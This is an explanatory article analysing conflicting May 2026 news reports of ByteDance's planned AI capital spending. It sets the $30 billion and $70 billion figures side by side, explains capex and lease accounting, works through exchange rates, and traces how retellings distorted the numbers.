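# ByteDance's 2026 AI spending: how the reported $30 billion and $70 billion figures fit together

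## What is capital spending, and why are ByteDance's figures uncertain?

ByteDance is a private Chinese internet company based in Beijing. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded it in 2012, and it first became known for its news aggregator, Toutiao. It became a giant through short video, launching Douyin in China in 2016 and its international sister app, TikTok, a year later. Gordon (2025), in *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*, put TikTok's audience at more than 1.5 billion people a month. ByteDance has since given up majority control of TikTok's American business, according to Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*. Its main AI product is the chatbot Doubao, which had 345 million monthly users by September 2026, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis.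 ByteDance also sells access to its AI models to other companies through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

All of these services run in data centres, and in May 2026 two news organisations reported very different figures for what ByteDance might spend that year on building and equipping them. Feng's South China Morning Post article, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026), gave a planned budget of more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering spending up to $70 billion.

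ByteDance's capital spending has no official figure. Companies listed on a stock exchange publish regular accounts that show what they spent on equipment. Everlyn and colleagues could therefore put the combined capital spending of three Chinese rivals, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, at $20 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Their total leaves out ByteDance, which they call the largest spender of all, because it is private and files no such accounts. ByteDance does occasionally dispute a reported figure. Gordon recounts that when Reuters reported in January 2025 that the company had set aside more than $20 billion for capital spending that year, ByteDance called the report "incorrect". This doesn't establish the real amount, because the reported figure could have been too high, too low, or about right in size but wrong about what it covered.

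### What counts as capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, chips and buildings. The company records the purchase as an asset instead of deducting its full cost from profit immediately. The IFRS Foundation's international accounting standard *IAS 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (2026) gives a workable definition of these assets as physical items that a company holds for use in its business and expects to use for more than one accounting period. The recorded cost includes import duties and the expense of delivering the item and getting it into working order, so a rack of AI chips is recorded at more than its invoice price. Outsiders cannot tell whether the people who spoke to reporters had this definition in mind.

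AI capex is the part of capex spent on AI infrastructure, so it excludes things like a new office block. Reporters often use the two terms interchangeably. Feng, for example, compares this year's "planned capital expenditure" with an earlier proposal for "AI capex" as if both covered the same things. They may well, but nobody outside the company can check.

Companies deduct running costs, such as salaries, electricity, advertising and most research, from profit in the year they arise. When ByteDance trains a new version of Doubao, the chips it bought for the job are capex, while the researchers' pay and the power bill are running costs. The distinction also matters in the cash flow statement, which tracks cash in and out. The IFRS Foundation explains that, since a 2009 amendment, a company may list a payment there as investment only if the payment creates a recorded asset. ByteDance's total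 spending on AI will therefore be larger than its AI capex, even when both figures are correct.

Rented computing power may or may not count as capex. Under an exemption in the IFRS Foundation's leasing standard, a tenant may treat payments on a lease of twelve months or less as an ordinary expense. A cloud contract that gives the customer no control over particular machines is not a lease, so its cost is also an expense. ByteDance rents a lot of computing power abroad, and some of it becomes public only through the supplier. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, obtained the use of those chips in Norway through Nscale, a British cloud company. Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for a share sale in the United States did not directly mention ByteDance,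 and a supporting document listed Spring only as a significant customer. Buying chips for a customer to rent is normally capex for the supplier, so a deal like this can give ByteDance a lot of computing power while adding little or nothing to its own capex.

Long leases are harder to classify, and they matter a great deal for ByteDance. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity, which would be close to 5 gigawatts, and that it rents nearly all of this. Its landlords include ChinData in northern China and Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). In wholesale leasing, the landlord usually provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. The servers then count as the tenant's capex, but the building may or may not.

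Suppose ByteDance signs a ten-year lease on a data centre at $1 billion a year. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Leases* (2026) requires a tenant with a lease of more than twelve months to record an asset (its right to use the building) and a matching debt to the landlord. At an interest rate of 5%, the ten yearly payments are worth about $7.7 billion today, so ByteDance would record roughly that much at the start. Because no cash has moved yet, the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 7 Statement of Cash Flows* (2026) requires the company to leave the investment out of its cash flow statement and disclose it elsewhere. When ByteDance pays the rent, the part that pays down the debt goes under financing, alongside loan repayments. The IASB, the board that writes these standards, chose that treatment because a lease debt resembles other debts. A model statement from the IFRS Foundation therefore lists equipment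 purchases under investing and lease payments under financing.

One building can therefore add $7.7 billion to this year's capex if the count includes newly leased assets, or nothing if it includes only cash purchases. An internal budget might instead include the first year's rent, $1 billion. Someone talking to a journalist could honestly call any of these figures "capex".

### How $30 billion of servers reaches profit and cash

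Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, in the systematic way that IAS Plus' *IAS 16 — Property, Plant and Equipment* outlines. If a company pays $30 billion for servers on 1 January, expects them to last five years and then be worth nothing, and spreads the cost evenly, it charges $6 billion a year against profit, even though all the cash is spent in January. The five-year life is a judgement, and changing it changes profit. For the same purchase, the charge would be $7.5 billion a year over four years or $5 billion a year over six.

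This imaginary company receives $100 billion of revenue and pays $60 billion in running costs, including taxes, in cash each year. It buys no more servers after the first year.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Five years in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Running costs | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Depreciation | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| **Net profit** | **34** | **34** | **170** |
| **Operating cash flow** | **40** | **40** | **200** |
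| Capital expenditure | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Free cash flow** | **10** | **40** | **170** |

Net profit is what is left of revenue after all costs, including accounting charges such as depreciation that involve no cash payment. Operating cash flow is the cash a business's operations bring in over a period, before capital expenditure. Accountants often calculate it by adding non-cash charges back to net profit, which here means $34 billion plus $6 billion. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, and it comes closest to showing whether a company can fund its building programme from its own business.

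Profit and free cash flow both total $170 billion over the five years, but in year 1 free cash flow is $10 billion, which is $24 billion lower than profit. Subtracting the year's capex from its profit would give only $4 billion, because it deducts the cost of the servers twice, once through depreciation and once in full.

If the company buys another $30 billion of servers every January, free cash flow stays at $10 billion a year. Depreciation rises by $6 billion each year as a new batch joins the old ones, until it reaches $30 billion in year 5. Profit falls from $34 billion to $10 billion over the same period. Early in a building boom, profit is therefore much higher than free cash flow. For real companies, the timing is less regular. Servers that start work in December add only a month's depreciation that year, and suppliers may ask for deposits or allow time to pay, so the cash can leave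 in a different year from the one in which the servers arrive.

### Budgets, discussions, estimates and results

Nearly everything the public knows about ByteDance's spending comes from news reports that cite unnamed people familiar with the matter. Such a report from a careful newsroom is decent evidence that someone in a position to know gave the reporter that number. Feng had two sources, which makes a mistake or an invention less likely, but both may have taken the number from the same internal document. Readers cannot see what the sources relied on, check what it counted as "capex", or judge why the sources were talking.

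Repeating the report adds no evidence, although it can look like confirmation. Bloomberg ran an item on the same budget the day Feng's article appeared, but Ground News' *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, which reproduces Bloomberg's text, shows that it was relaying the South China Morning Post. Repetition can also lose details. Feng's sources spoke of *more than* 200 billion yuan and a rise of *at least* 25%. Bloomberg's item and a similar one from TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, dropped those qualifiers and presented the minimums as point estimates.

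Feng's figure is a budget, so it reflects what ByteDance planned to spend at the time, and the plan for 2026 had already changed. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the plans, reported that the company expected to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026 (summarised in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Less than five months later the budget was at least a quarter larger. One of Feng's sources attributed the increase partly to higher memory chip prices, so some of the extra money may buy no extra computing power.

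Bloomberg reported on 27 May that ByteDance was "considering" an increase in spending and "discussing" as much as $70 billion. That figure is the top of a range, and the article's opening paragraphs don't give the lower end. ByteDance may approve the full amount, approve less, or spread it over a longer period. The report would still be accurate if the company settled on $45 billion, for example.

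Analysts outside the company also estimate its capital spending from whatever evidence they can find. According to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*, the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities put ByteDance's capital spending at 80 billion yuan for 2024 and expected 160 billion for 2025, including 90 billion for computing power. The Financial Times story put AI infrastructure spending in 2025 at about 150 billion yuan. The forecast therefore seems to have been good, but the Financial Times figure is second-hand and may cover only AI capital spending.

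Figures for money already spent are the most reliable kind, and for a listed company an auditor checks them. ByteDance's results, like its plans, reach the public through news reports. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* revealed its net profit for the first half of 2026, citing three people with knowledge of the accounts. Because these people were describing past results, their figures should be more reliable than talk about a budget. But readers still don't have the notes to the accounts, where a company would explain how it treats its leases.

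### Yuan and dollars

The South China Morning Post's sources gave their figure in yuan and Bloomberg published its own in dollars, so any comparison needs an exchange rate. The average for May 2026 was 6.7996 yuan to the dollar, according to FRED's *Chinese Yuan Renminbi to U.S. Dollar Spot Exchange Rate* (2026), a Federal Reserve data series. At about 6.8, the two conversions are:

- 200 billion yuan ÷ 6.8 ≈ $29 billion
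- $70 billion × 6.8 ≈ 475 billion yuan

The exact day used for the exchange rate hardly matters, because the smaller figure comes to about $29 billion either way. China's official rate was 6.8502 yuan to the dollar the day before Feng's article, according to Xinhua's *Chinese yuan weakens to 6.8502 against USD Friday* (2026), and 6.8288 the day before Bloomberg's, according to MNI's *PBOC Sets Yuan Parity Lower At 6.8288 Tues; +6.20% Y/Y*.

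Some outlets used older exchange rates. TechNode converted 200 billion yuan to $28 billion, which implies about 7.1 yuan to the dollar. The yuan had been that weak a year earlier, in May 2025, when MNI recorded an official rate of 7.2008. Feng's $30 billion is slightly high, either because of rounding or to allow for "more than". Headlines of $28 billion, $29.4 billion and $30 billion in May 2026 therefore all referred to one budget of a little over 200 billion yuan. The choice of exchange rate changes the dollar value of that budget by a billion or two, while the figure Bloomberg reported is about $40 billion higher.

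## What did the two reports say?

On 22 December 2025, before either of the May reports, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had preliminary plans for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending* (2025). ByteDance had spent about 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the planned rise was only about 7%.

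### The December 2025 plan

No other newsroom seems to have independently confirmed the plan. Reuters wrote the same day that it could not immediately verify the Financial Times report (Shah, 2025, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*). Reuters converted the 160 billion yuan to $22.74 billion, and SiliconANGLE converted it to $23.1 billion. At the May 2026 exchange rate, it is about $23.5 billion.

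ByteDance had set aside around 85 billion yuan of this for AI processors, the chips that train AI models and run them for users. That is 53% of the total, although Invezz's *TikTok owner plans $23B investment in AI capex* (2025) describes it as "nearly half". The other 75 billion yuan was for everything else.

The processor figure depended on decisions by the US and Chinese governments. ByteDance wanted chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI processors. President Trump had recently said he would let Nvidia sell its previous-generation H200 chip to China, but the Chinese government had not yet allowed companies there to buy it. ByteDance might spend more on processors if the restrictions eased. Otherwise, SiliconANGLE reported, the company expected to rent more data centres abroad, and some of that rent might not be recorded as capex.

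Estimates of ByteDance's Nvidia purchases differed widely. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that ByteDance would probably buy 20,000 H200 chips at about $20,000 each if both governments agreed. That comes to $400 million, or roughly 3% of the processor budget. Reuters gave a much higher figure of about 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips in 2026 if the H200 sales went ahead, which *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* repeats. The Reuters figure for this one supplier is higher than the Financial Times figure for all AI processors. The smaller purchase may have been a first order and the larger one what ByteDance hoped to buy over the full year. Either way, a single decision in Beijing could have changed ByteDance's total by tens of billions of yuan.

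The Financial Times published the 150 billion yuan figure for 2025 with more than a week of the year left, so it was at best a close estimate of the full-year total. SiliconANGLE describes that figure as spending on AI infrastructure and the 160 billion as capital expenditure. Shah uses both terms, describing the plan as capital expenditure to build AI infrastructure. Nobody reported whether the 160 billion included any purchases unrelated to AI.

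### The South China Morning Post report of 9 May

Two people familiar with the matter told Feng and Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post that ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to more than 200 billion yuan, which the newspaper converted to $30 billion. Feng reported the increase on the afternoon of Saturday 9 May 2026, though some retellings date it to 10 May.

The rise of "at least 25%" in the headline is the increase from the old 2026 plan to the new one, not growth over 2025. It follows from the two budget figures, since the old plan was 160 billion yuan and the new one was "more than 200" billion. Compared with the 150 billion yuan that the Financial Times gave for 2025, the new budget was an increase of at least a third.

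Feng calls the old figure "AI capex" and the new one "planned capital expenditure", and the difference could matter a lot. If the old figure covered only AI and the new one covered all of ByteDance's capital spending, including, say, 40 billion yuan for warehouses and offices, the AI part would still be 160 billion yuan. The reported increase would then come entirely from a change in what the figure counts.

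Both figures probably cover roughly the same things. Feng's sources compared them directly and gave reasons for the rise, which would be odd if ByteDance had only changed the definition. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* also treats the whole 200 billion as AI infrastructure spending. The Decoder had no separate source, though, so this only shows how a specialist outlet understood the article.

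One of Feng's two sources attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips, which AI servers need in large quantities. The source didn't say how much of the extra 40 billion yuan was due to each.

The Financial Times had said that ByteDance might spend more if restrictions on Nvidia were eased. By 9 May, Washington had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Beijing had still not let Chinese companies import it. ByteDance had therefore raised its budget without the approval that, in December, had seemed most likely to lead to an increase.

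According to Feng, the company was instead giving a larger share of the budget to Chinese AI chips, to reduce its geopolitical risk and because Beijing was urging companies to buy them. Feng doesn't attribute this to either source and gives no percentages, so readers can't work out how much money moved. The whole budget had grown, so the share for Chinese chips could have risen without any cut in planned spending on foreign ones.

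The Decoder mentions two of ByteDance's overseas projects alongside the budget, a $25 billion project in Thailand and a further data centre in Finland worth $1.2 billion. The Thai project alone would take up about five-sixths of a $30 billion budget. ByteDance is very unlikely to have planned to pay for all of it in 2026 while also buying tens of billions of yuan of processors, so the $25 billion probably covers several years and shouldn't be added to the annual figure.

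### The Bloomberg report of 27 May

Bloomberg published its story eighteen days later. It had relayed the South China Morning Post's report on 9 May, so its newsroom knew about the $30 billion figure when it reported the $70 billion one.

Bloomberg's sources, also unnamed, said ByteDance was considering more than doubling its capital spending from the 2025 level and discussing as much as $70 billion for 2026, to build data centres and other AI infrastructure. According to Bloomberg, the aim was to lead the Chinese AI market and challenge the top American companies abroad. It is unclear from the report whether the $70 billion was all of ByteDance's capital spending or only the AI part, though a plan that size would have to consist mostly of AI infrastructure.

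Asia Tech Review, a newsletter that summarised the story, gives the range behind the headline as 400 billion to 500 billion yuan, or $59 billion to $74 billion. The top of that range is a little above the "as much as $70 billion" in Bloomberg's own text. The most likely explanation is that the sources gave round numbers in yuan and Bloomberg chose a round number in dollars, since $70 billion converts to about 475 billion yuan, an unlikely figure for a budget proposal.

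Even the low end of Bloomberg's range, $59 billion, is about twice the budget that Feng had reported less than three weeks earlier. The two reports would therefore disagree even if Bloomberg had not put the highest figure in its headline.

Asia Tech Review puts ByteDance's 2025 capital spending at around $25 billion. Spending $70 billion in 2026 would be 2.8 times that, and the bottom of the range would be nearly 2.4 times, so "more than double" is accurate for the whole range.

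ByteDance had also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if the economy and business conditions stayed favourable, according to a later Bloomberg story that 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026) retells in Chinese. This figure was even more tentative than the one for 2026, but it suggests that the people in these discussions saw $70 billion as a step in a longer expansion rather than a single year of unusually heavy buying.

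*ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a short stock-market summary, describes the figures as preliminary and subject to quarterly review. This is weak evidence by itself, since similar summaries made several mistakes with the same story. But it fits Bloomberg's wording ("considering" and "discussing") and a 凤凰网 report on 19 August, nearly three months after the first story, that ByteDance was still considering the increase to $70 billion. Quarterly reviews would also let the company start the year on one budget and move to another as chips and sites became available.

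Bloomberg's sources were more definite about funding, saying that the company will pay for much of the spending from the roughly $50 billion of profit it earned in 2025. Other reporting disputes that profit figure. "Much of" is imprecise, but even the full $50 billion would fall $9 billion short of the bottom of the range and $20 billion short of the headline figure.

Spending on this scale would put ByteDance far ahead of its Chinese rivals. Simonetta, in *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI* in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that Tencent's capital expenditure was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and Alibaba's was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026. ByteDance's budget as Feng reported it would roughly match their combined total of about 205 billion yuan, and Bloomberg's range would be about two to two and a half times that total.

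ByteDance would still spend far less than the largest American companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced up to $725 billion between them for 2026, and $70 billion is about a tenth of that. Meta alone expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, according to Asia Tech Review. Simonetta cites analysts who think the gap in computing power would be smaller than the gap in spending, because data centres cost less to build in China. That advantage wouldn't apply to the sites ByteDance is building in Finland or Thailand.

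Bloomberg also identified ByteDance as the unnamed large customer for which Qualcomm, an American chip company, was developing custom AI chips. Simonetta describes an agreement to buy millions of them. Such an order makes a very large building programme more believable, but neither account gives a price or delivery schedule, so we can't tell how much of the money ByteDance would spend in 2026.

### The figures side by side

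| | Financial Times | South China Morning Post | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 December 2025 | 9 May 2026 | 27 May 2026 |
| Figure for 2026 | 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) | $70 billion (about 475 billion yuan) |
| Qualifier | "about" | "more than" | "as much as" |
| Status | Preliminary plan | Increased plan | Under discussion |
| Scope | Capital expenditure to build AI infrastructure | "Capital expenditure", but compared with earlier "AI capex" | Capital spending, for data centres and other AI infrastructure |
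| Sources | Two unnamed people | Two unnamed people | Unnamed people |
| Compared with | AI infrastructure spending in 2025, about 150 billion yuan | The December plan for 2026 | Capital spending in 2025, about $25 billion |
| Company comment | None known | None known | None known |

In August, Bloomberg repeated the $70 billion figure in a story about a bank loan, and ByteDance's spokesperson did not comment, according to 凤凰网. The company does sometimes deny such figures, as it did publicly with a reported capex figure in January 2025. But its silence here is only weak confirmation, because many companies don't discuss their budgets.

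The three newsrooms measured the increases from different starting points, so "at least 25%" and "more than double" look further apart than they are. To put the figures on the same base, the last column below converts $25 billion to 170 billion yuan, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Figure for 2026 | Change from 150 billion yuan in 2025 | Change from $25 billion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| December plan: 160 billion yuan | +7% | −6% |
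| South China Morning Post: 200 billion yuan | +33% | +18% |
| Bloomberg, bottom of range: 400 billion yuan | +167% | +135% |
| Bloomberg, top of range: 500 billion yuan | +233% | +194% |

The −6% is a reason to be cautious about the 2025 figures. If ByteDance spent $25 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, it was planning a small cut, yet the Financial Times reported an increase. The $25 billion may include capital spending outside AI, or ByteDance may have spent more in the last weeks of 2025 than the Financial Times's sources expected. The $25 billion is also approximate, so the real figure could be a billion or two lower. The main disagreement is much the same with either 2025 figure as the base. The South China Morning Post reported a rise of between a fifth and a third, and Bloomberg reported that spending might more than double.

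### How the $70 billion figure changed in retelling

Other outlets mostly repeated the South China Morning Post's figure accurately, though some dropped its qualifiers or used old exchange rates. The Decoder kept both "over 200 billion yuan" and "at least a 25 percent increase". Outlets repeated Bloomberg's story less accurately, perhaps because most of it was behind a paywall and it contained several figures for different years.

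The $89 billion figure is US$70 billion converted to Singapore dollars. The Straits Times, a Singaporean newspaper, ran the story on 28 May with $89 billion as its headline figure, and by the next day at least one website had copied this as US$89 billion. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) gives US$29.6 billion as S$37.6 billion, a rate of 1.27. At that rate, US$70 billion is S$89 billion. US$89 billion would be about 605 billion yuan, well outside the range that Bloomberg reported.

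One machine-written summary gave the figure as $700 billion, which would have put ByteDance almost level with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined. This could be a simple slip, but it may also have come from a mistranslation. Chinese counts large sums in units of 亿 (*yi*), or 100 million, so the Chinese versions of the story write $70 billion as 700亿美元. Keeping the 700 but translating 亿 as "billion" makes the figure ten times too large.

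*ByteDance Considers Up to $70 Billion in AI Infrastructure Spending for 2025*, another automated summary, got the year wrong. Bloomberg's story came out five months after 2025 ended, and the page itself quotes Bloomberg's sentence about "this year". The writer or program may have taken the year from the 2025 profit that was supposed to fund the spending. Anyone who relied on this page for ByteDance's 2025 capex would get a number nearly three times too high.

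The retellings also made the plan sound more settled. Asia Tech Review wrote that ByteDance had "committed to doubling" its capital spending, to more than $70 billion. The same newsletter said the company *could* spend 400 billion to 500 billion yuan, which is much closer to what Bloomberg had reported. Its arithmetic is also wrong, because doubling $25 billion gives $50 billion. "More than $70 billion" is possible at the top of the yuan range, but it turns Bloomberg's upper limit into a minimum. Even 凤凰网, which kept the word "considering", dropped "as much as" and wrote of an increase *to* $70 billion.

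Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing up to $70 billion for "this year", but Simonetta changed the period to "between 2026 and 2027" in the English version of the article, which Il Sole 24 Ore produced with AI translation. This is the most important change for comparing the two May reports, because it would make them nearly agree. Spread evenly over two years, $70 billion would be $35 billion a year, only a little above the "more than 200 billion yuan" in the South China Morning Post. Bloomberg's wording and the separate $100 billion for 2027 rule out that reading.

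## How can both figures be right?

Strictly speaking, the two reports do not contradict each other. "More than 200 billion yuan" is a lower limit and "as much as $70 billion" is an upper limit, so any total between about $29 billion and $70 billion fits both.

The wording "more than 200 billion yuan" does little to reconcile the two figures, because the top of Bloomberg's range, 475 billion yuan, is about 2.4 times that amount. Someone who knew that a company planned to spend 475 billion wouldn't describe the plan as "more than 200 billion". Even the bottom of the range, 400 billion yuan, is twice the earlier budget.

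The sources must therefore have been describing different things, or the same thing at different times, unless one group was wrong. Neither newsroom seems to have explained the gap. The opening paragraphs of Bloomberg's story don't mention the 200 billion yuan budget. Asia Tech Review and Simonetta both passed on further details from the story, and they don't mention the budget either. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from wording, dates and amounts.

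There are four main possible explanations, and more than one may be true. ByteDance may have had a budget and been considering a proposal to raise it. The budget may have grown during May. The two figures may have counted different kinds of spending. The sources may have worked in different parts of the company or had different reasons for talking.

### A budget and a proposal to raise it

If ByteDance had a working budget of a little over 200 billion yuan while its leaders were discussing a much bigger one, both numbers would have been in circulation at the same time, and people inside the company would have described the smaller as settled and the larger as tentative.

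The wording of both reports fits this explanation well. Feng reported that ByteDance had already allocated a larger share of the money to Chinese chips, and companies usually divide up a budget after agreeing on its rough size. Bloomberg's sources gave a range 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) wide, which looks more like a set of options than a decision.

On 3 September, a 凤凰网 report on ByteDance's bank loan still described the $70 billion as under consideration. This is limited evidence that the company was still undecided, because news writers often reuse a background paragraph for months and the wording closely follows Bloomberg's from May. If ByteDance had still been undecided in September, it would have had only four months left to spend the extra money.

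The main difficulty is the size of the proposal. ByteDance's previous revision raised planned spending by 25% or a little more, while this one would at least double it. It is unclear why the company would settle on 200 billion yuan while seriously discussing 400 billion.

The budget may have covered what ByteDance was confident it could buy, and the proposal what it would buy if more chips and sites became available. The December plan had already left room for this kind of extra spending.

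But easier access to Nvidia's H200 chip wouldn't be enough to account for the difference between the two figures. The Taiwanese technology news site DIGITIMES, citing Reuters, reported that Nvidia was aiming to ship 40,000 to 80,000 of these chips to China in a first batch. At the $20,000 each that ByteDance expected to pay, the whole batch would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion. Reuters linked a much larger sum to Nvidia purchases, 100 billion yuan for the year, but that is only a little over a third of the 275 billion yuan difference. A proposal of this size would have to include a lot of other hardware, such as Chinese processors or servers for sites abroad.

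This explanation is unconfirmed. No published report has yet identified 200 billion yuan as the approved budget and 400 billion to 500 billion yuan as its proposed replacement.

### A budget that grew during May

ByteDance may instead have dropped the 200 billion yuan plan before Bloomberg's sources spoke. If so, there should be an event that prompted the change, and later reports should treat the higher figure as the plan.

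The budget had already grown once, and other companies were raising theirs. On 6 May the research firm TrendForce predicted that nine large cloud companies, including ByteDance, would spend a combined $830 billion or so in 2026. It had raised its forecast for their spending growth from 61% to 79%, according to GMT8 Press' *Byte boosts again! Global AI investment continues to rise*. That revision increased the expected total by about 11% (1.79 ÷ 1.61), whereas ByteDance would have had to at least double its own budget.

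Eighteen days is very little time for such a change, though the real interval could have been longer. Feng's article appeared on 9 May but gives no date for the new plan, which ByteDance may have drawn up weeks earlier. There is also no obvious trigger for the change in the published reports. Bloomberg connected ByteDance with Qualcomm's custom chips in May, but Qualcomm had announced the customer, without naming it, at the end of April, before Feng's article.

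The timing also makes a firm plan for $70 billion hard to believe. If ByteDance had been spending evenly towards 200 billion yuan for the year, or about 17 billion a month, it would have spent 83 billion by the end of May. To reach 475 billion by the end of December, it would then have to spend 56 billion a month, more than three times as much. Even the bottom of Bloomberg's range would require 45 billion a month. Real spending is less even, and ByteDance could have ordered a lot of equipment for delivery late in the year, but a company can't triple its rate of building just by raising its budget.

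Evidence of a formal decision or large new orders from suppliers in May would support this explanation. Without such evidence, it remains possible that the discussions started or became more serious in May while the official budget did not change.

### How much could dearer memory explain?

One of Feng's sources gave rising memory prices as a reason for the earlier increase, from 160 billion to more than 200 billion yuan. If memory prices kept climbing, they could have pushed the budget up again without ByteDance planning any more computing power. The extra cost is easy to work out in principle:

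extra cost = original budget × memory's share of the budget × rise in memory prices

The table starts from the December plan of 160 billion yuan. It uses a range of assumed values for memory's share of ByteDance's costs and the prices ByteDance pays, because the company hasn't published either.

| Memory's share of the original budget | Prices rise 50% | Prices double | Prices triple |
|---|---|---|---|
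| 10% | 8 billion yuan | 16 billion yuan | 32 billion yuan |
| 20% | 16 billion yuan | 32 billion yuan | 64 billion yuan |
| 30% | 24 billion yuan | 48 billion yuan | 96 billion yuan |

Several of these combinations would cover most or all of the 40 billion yuan increase that Feng reported. Microsoft's spending provides a rough check. The company attributed $25 billion of its $190 billion in capital expenditure to higher component prices, according to GMT8 Press. That is about 15% more than the $165 billion it would otherwise have spent. The same percentage increase on ByteDance's original 160 billion yuan would be 24 billion yuan, or about 60% of the increase Feng reported.

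Microsoft's figure could be too high or too low for ByteDance. It covers all components, so the part due to memory is smaller. But ByteDance rents most of its data centres, so servers probably make up a larger share of its capital spending than of Microsoft's. ByteDance's December plan may already have allowed for some of the price rise. About half of the 40 billion yuan seems a reasonable guess, with a wide margin of error.

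Higher memory prices can't explain the jump from 200 billion to 475 billion yuan. Even if memory made up 30% of the smaller budget, or 60 billion yuan, its price would have had to reach more than five and a half times its early-May level to add 275 billion. Reaching the bottom of Bloomberg's range would still require a price more than four times that level. If memory had become that expensive in less than three weeks, every company building data centres would have been revising its budget.

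### Different kinds of spending

The figures could also differ because they cover different spending. Feng's figure might cover only AI infrastructure, while Bloomberg's might cover all capital expenditure. The smaller figure might instead be for China and the larger one for the whole world, or the larger one might include leases.

A difference in scope should also show up in the 2025 figures. SiliconANGLE put AI infrastructure spending that year at 150 billion yuan, roughly $21 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Asia Tech Review's figure for all capital spending, $25 billion, is only about 17% higher, and the difference is even smaller at the May 2026 exchange rate. Zheshang Securities' forecast for the year, 160 billion yuan, falls between the two.

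Adding 17% to the 200 billion yuan budget gives about $34 billion. A difference in scope as large as the one in 2025 would therefore explain about $5 billion of the $40 billion gap.

A difference in scope could explain the whole gap only if the spending that Bloomberg's sources counted and Feng's left out grew from about $4 billion in 2025 to about $40 billion in 2026, while spending on AI infrastructure grew by only a third. That would be highly implausible if the omitted spending were on offices, warehouses and other things unrelated to AI. Bloomberg's sources were also talking specifically about data centres and AI infrastructure.

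Leases are a more serious possibility, because a small change in annual rent can change recorded assets by a large amount. On the terms of the earlier ten-year example, ByteDance could add $40 billion to its recorded assets by signing new leases with rent of a little over $5 billion a year.

ServerNews reports that China has data centres with about 20 gigawatts of capacity under development. Abroad, ByteDance is investing billions of dollars in leases to get legal access to Nvidia's best hardware, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*.

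The problem with this explanation is that Bloomberg's sources described the 2026 figure as "more than double" the $25 billion for 2025. If the 2025 figure had included new leases as assets, they could have accounted for only about $4 billion of it after subtracting the Financial Times's figure for AI infrastructure. That equals roughly half a billion dollars of new yearly rent, which looks low for a company that rents nearly all its Chinese capacity and was expanding quickly. More likely, the 2025 figure mostly left leases out, in which case it would be strange to describe a 2026 figure that included them as "more than double". The sources may still have compared the two figures without checking whether both included leases, since people outside accounting departments are often careless about this.

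It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the $30 billion covers only China and the $70 billion covers the whole world. ByteDance has good reasons to build abroad, where it can use chips that it can't obtain at home. But this explanation would put nearly 60% of its capital spending abroad, and Asia Tech Review says only that the company earns "over 30%" of its revenue there.

A breakdown of spending by country, with leases shown separately, would settle the matter. ByteDance would probably have to publish something like it to list its shares. Simonetta describes the company as a leading candidate for a listing, but says it has given no concrete sign of planning one.

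### The projects in Thailand and Finland

ByteDance's known overseas projects are another way to test whether spending abroad could fill the gap. By far the largest is a TikTok project in Thailand worth 842 billion baht, or about $25 billion. Thailand's Board of Investment, the government agency that approves and promotes investment, cleared it on 6 May 2026, three days before Feng's article. According to the board's *Thailand Approves $29 Billion Investment Wave as Data Center Demand Surges* (2026), TikTok will install more servers and expand data storage and processing in Bangkok and two neighbouring provinces.

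The $25 billion for Thailand and the little over $2 billion for two data centres in Finland are spread over several years, so they can't be added in full to the South China Morning Post's $30 billion budget figure for 2026. That rules out this sum as an explanation for Bloomberg's higher figure, even though the total, about $57 billion, is close to the bottom of Bloomberg's range.

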